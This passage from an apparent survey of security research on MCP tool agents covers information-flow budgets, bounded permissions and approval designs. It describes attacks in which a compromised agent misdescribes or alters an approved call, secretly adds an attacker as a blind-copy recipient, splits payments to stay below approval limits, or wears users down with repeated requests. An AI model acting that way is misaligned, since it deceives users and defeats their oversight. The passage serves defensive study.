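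CaMeL's separation may not keep out a false claim in a tool description. The planner needs to know which tools it can use, and if the host gives it the suppliers' own text, the claim reaches the model that CaMeL trusts. The planner might then include the upload in its plan. The remaining protection would be the policy check, which could still deny the call if the labels on the contacts did not list the scheduling company as a permitted reader.

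ChainCaps, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, needs no separate planner. It is a program between the agent and its MCP servers that attaches a budget to each piece of data, meaning the set of destinations the data may still reach. If a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *xₖ* into an output *y*, the output's budget is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*xₖ*),

where Pass(*t*) is a limit that the tool's manifest sets on its outputs. A manifest is a file that lists what a tool can read and affect. An intersection never contains anything that was missing from one of its parts, so a budget can shrink or stay the same along a chain of calls but cannot grow. Without a special exception, the agent cannot send data anywhere that one of its original sources was not allowed to go.

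Suppose data from the calendar may go to the user's screen or to Dana, and data from the address book may go only to the user's screen. If the agent reads both, the only destination allowed for both is the user's screen. ChainCaps would block the upload to the scheduling company. It would also block the message to Dana, because it cannot determine which parts of the context influenced the model's wording and so applies the tightest budget to everything the model writes. The user would need to authorise a one-time exception for that message.

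When Jiang and colleagues removed ChainCaps' tracking of the model's context, the share of attacks it blocked fell by seven percentage points. When they reset the context budget between tasks, false alarms in a set of difficult harmless scenarios fell from 45% to 20%.

In the main test, five models each attempted 56 tasks with an attack and 26 harmless ones, three times each.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
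|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

These results depend on accurate manifests. In a separate test of manifest quality, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts had written the manifests, but only 27.3% when the manifests were naive. Jiang and colleagues assume that manifests are trustworthy, but acknowledge that a malicious server could hide an effect or set too generous a limit. A host that accepted the supplier's own manifest would therefore be relying on the supplier's word again. ChainCaps also uses keywords in tool names and descriptions to guess which unfamiliar tools send data out. This caught every such tool in the researchers' survey, but it also wrongly flagged many others, and a dishonest supplier could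 avoid the keywords.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a related design for agents that delegate work to other agents. A policy engine issues a signed, short-lived token for a call only if every check passes. An agent that delegates the work can pass on a token for the same action and object, but its spending limit, lifetime and scope for further delegation can only shrink. A subagent could not turn "send it once I approve" into "send it", as long as the original token contained the condition. However, one of the checks compares the purpose the agent states with an approved list. An agent that believes a false claim of consent could sincerely state an approved purpose, so the other checks have to provide the protection.

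### Bounded permissions instead of "always allow"

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system designed to replace broad stored permissions with narrower ones. ConLeash records where the data in each tool call comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs something. An earlier permission covers a new call only if the call stays within it in all four respects. Otherwise, ConLeash asks the user and offers a choice of several limits, such as one file or the folder that contains it.

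Suppose an agent is about to email a product brochure to a customer. An ordinary host might offer to always allow the email tool, which would cover any attachment and any recipient. ConLeash instead offers permissions to send certain files to certain recipients. The user can also prohibit actions in plain words, for example by saying that the agent must never send outsiders files that aren't in the project folder. Later permissions cannot override such a prohibition.

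Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 simulated sessions based on 13 real MCP servers. It flagged all 1,440 calls that went beyond an earlier permission and 341 of the 356 that broke a prohibition. It let 98.3% of permitted calls run without a prompt. But mistakes add up over a session, and ConLeash made every decision correctly in 82.6% of sessions that used several servers.

They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond what the developer had previously allowed. An "always allow" permission for the tool would have caught none of these, while ConLeash caught 278 (95.5%). In one session, an agent that had been working in one project's folder later deleted a folder belonging to another project, and a permission for the whole tool would have allowed both actions.

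Claude Code's auto mode caught six of the 291. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor measure of auto mode, because the mode's classifier looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and does not track the limits of earlier permissions. They also used ConLeash's own definition of a limit to decide which calls counted, which favours ConLeash.

ConLeash has a larger weakness against false claims of consent. A language model reads the tool's specification to label each call, and a fixed calculation then uses those labels to make the decision. A misleading description could therefore lead to the wrong labels. Li and colleagues exclude malicious servers from their threat model, so their tests do not show how often this would happen. ConLeash also cannot express that a permission lasts only for today, so it lacks the expiry that a full grant contains.

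### What an approval has to prove

When no grant covers a call, the host has to ask, and the answer becomes a new grant. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, require that an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and that the approval applies to exactly the action that runs. They compare this with European rules for online payments, under which the code a payer enters is valid only for the amount and payee she saw.

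If the agent writes the prompt, the user approves the agent's description of a call, which may differ from the call the host runs. A malicious agent can lie in the description, and an honest agent that believed the scheduling company's claim could mislead her by accident, for instance by asking whether to continue with the contact sharing she agreed to at setup. She might say yes because she assumes that she did agree, and her approval would then be real even though it was based on a false claim.

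In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks her agent to email a report to her boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an attacker. The researchers gave this case to 15 language models acting as reviewers, a role that some agents already assign to a model. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which did not mention the copy, but refused it when they saw a card that the software had built from the tool call itself, which listed both recipients.

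Their own design, ASU, runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. It converts the call to a standard form, stores it and creates the approval card from the stored call. The user's phone signs a hash of the stored call, which ASU then runs. If the agent submits different inputs in the meantime, the hashes do not match and nothing runs.

The researchers compared several approval designs under two attacks to separate the effects of these features. In one attack, the agent changed the inputs after the approval. In the other, the agent described the user's task but requested something else. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

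| Approval design | Agent changes the call after approval | Agent misdescribes the call |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code that does not name the call | 100% | 54% |
| Card worded by the agent, tied to the call | 0% | 54% |
| Card built from the call, on the agent's machine | 0% | 3% |
| Card built from the call, on the user's phone (ASU) | 0% | 3% |

Tying the approval to the call stops changes to the call after approval, but it does not help if the user approves the wrong call. To guard against that, the card must be generated from the call. The phone made no difference in these two tests because the simulated attacker never took over the screen of the agent's machine. The phone would still protect the user if that happened, and it leaves a signed record that others can verify.

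Simple programs played the user in place of people, and the 3% assumes a program that compares everything on the card with the task. When the program accepted whatever the agent wrote, ASU did no better than the agent's own card, at 54%, because ASU's card also displayed the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box reduced the rate to 5%. For safety, a host could leave out the agent's explanation, including any statement that the user has already agreed.

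As reviewers, the language models refused 23 attacks 30% of the time when they saw the agent's description and 98% of the time when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card and none shown through the agent's description. Most of those refusals were an artifact of the test, because the messages contained placeholder text that the models treated as suspicious. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, the rate would have been about 2%.

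Many products do not yet meet the two conditions. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks and other programs for running agents. They were able to test eight approval mechanisms to see whether each approval was tied to its action. Three resisted their attempts to change the approved action, one resisted in part and four failed. LangGraph, for example, runs whatever inputs are in its saved state when the agent resumes, even if someone has altered them since the user approved them.

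Elicitation, the MCP procedure through which a server can ask the user a question, has a related gap because the host's MCP software passes on the server's message unchanged. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both went ahead after the user accepted. The MCP specification already directs servers to use a different mode for sensitive matters. A host should not record the user's answer as permission for a call unless the host also shows the user what the call will do.

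In one scripted scenario, which closely resembles a claimed approval, the agent claimed that the user had asked it to save something to memory, and the host's policy allowed the action without a prompt. The attack succeeded under every approval design because the user was never prompted. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that the host must not use an agent's claim about what the user asked for to decide whether to prompt her. The agent in their test was compromised, but an agent that believed a false tool description could make the same claim in good faith, with the same result.

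### The cost of asking

A host that asks about everything will tire its users, who may then approve without reading. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, measured how hard this is to avoid for computer commands. Weng's prototype works out what a command would do and shows the user this instead of the agent's summary. It lets commands through without a prompt if they use programs on a trusted list and appear harmless. If it cannot work out what a command would do, it displays a prompt that states this and requests approval.

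Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands. The first contains 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs, and the prototype let 10.0% of them through without asking, all using programs on its trusted list. The second contains 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype asked for approval of 95.9% of them and marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, mostly because the program was not on the list. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through.

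The 95.9% figure probably overstates how often a developer would see a prompt. The collection covers more than 6,500 programs and gives rare and common ones equal weight, while most people use a few programs repeatedly. The prototype also assumes that the agent cannot bypass it, which a real product would have to ensure. But the trade-off does not depend on the exact figures, as long as the host evaluates each command without information about what the user has already allowed.

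A record of grants gives the host another way to reduce prompts, because it need not ask again about something the user has clearly permitted. The ConLeash paper reports a test of this with 16 people. Before the study, 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting but limited permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for unlimited permissions under the ordinary prompt. Those limited permissions let 41.9% of tool calls run without another prompt. The study was small and used short tasks, so it cannot show whether people would keep choosing sensible limits after months of use.

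Lasting permissions also make careless approval more harmful. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attack in which an agent reuses a permission to send something to a new recipient. ASU can offer to allow similar actions in future, within limits shown on the card. For a simulated user who reads the main details but sometimes misses a change, this option reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 0%. For one who often approves without reading, it increased the rate from 30% to 70%, because one approval also covered later actions.

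An attacker who controls the agent can exploit fatigue by sending repeated requests until the user gives in. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven mechanisms, none of which limited the number of requests. ASU allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, the attack still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time against the simulated user, compared with 100% without them.

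Asking fewer questions is not always safer either. In another simulation, each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the host asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks under that last policy came from actions the host no longer asked about. The researchers assumed the rate at which users tire, and different assumptions changed how the three policies ranked. The case for asking about new recipients still seems strong for false claims of consent, because the scheduling company's claim is meant to allow sending data to someone new.

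### Rules and what the user wanted

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. In Progent's worked example, the final rule lets the agent post any text to the user's own Slack account, so a planted instruction could still change the summary. In the calendar example, permission to send Dana a time would not stop the agent from choosing a bad time, or from mentioning the medical appointment that makes Tuesday impossible, unless the permission also limited what the message could contain.

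Small actions can also add up. Kodathala and colleagues had an agent split a large payment into pieces, each too small to need approval. This always worked when the host only checked each payment separately, and never worked when it also limited the total. By default, ASU requests approval again after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes. Such limits are easy to set for money but much harder for something like embarrassment.

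Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, object more generally that a host can check exactly whether an action follows the rules, both before and after the action, but can only estimate whether it does what the user wanted. The host can't fully confirm that estimate later, because the user's feedback also reflects how things turned out. Bhatia and Neuman recommend reporting the two results separately and requiring more confidence when an action is harder to reverse.

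This objection limits what a successful check proves. A matching grant shows that the user permitted a kind of action, but the agent may still have misjudged what she hoped to achieve. The objection weakens a refusal much less, because the host can see, without knowing her wishes, that she has issued no grant for her address book. An estimate of her wishes could be another reason to ask, for instance when a permitted message contains something unusually private. It should not replace a missing grant, because the model making the estimate may be relying on the same false description that misled the agent.

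Bhatia and Neuman also argue that a correct refusal can hurt the user. In their example, an assistant pays a deposit to reserve a rental flat for a user and then has to send her application documents. The letting agency's agent demands her full bank history and biometric identification, which she never agreed to share. A security monitor stops the process, and she loses the deposit and the flat. A person in the same position could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

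They propose that the host show the user the choice before abandoning a task if doing so would cause her irreversible harm. They also propose that each permission include instructions for undoing its effects where possible, such as releasing a payment that is still pending. They have not tested either proposal. The user may be asleep when the question arrives, and they warn that easy ways of undoing mistakes could tempt developers to check less carefully beforehand.

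In the calendar example, the host can refuse to share the contacts and still allow the meeting. Progent already returns an explanation when it blocks a call, so that the agent can try something else. Here, the agent could call the scheduling tool again and leave the optional contact list empty. The user would still get her hour with Dana on Thursday without sharing her address book with the scheduling company.
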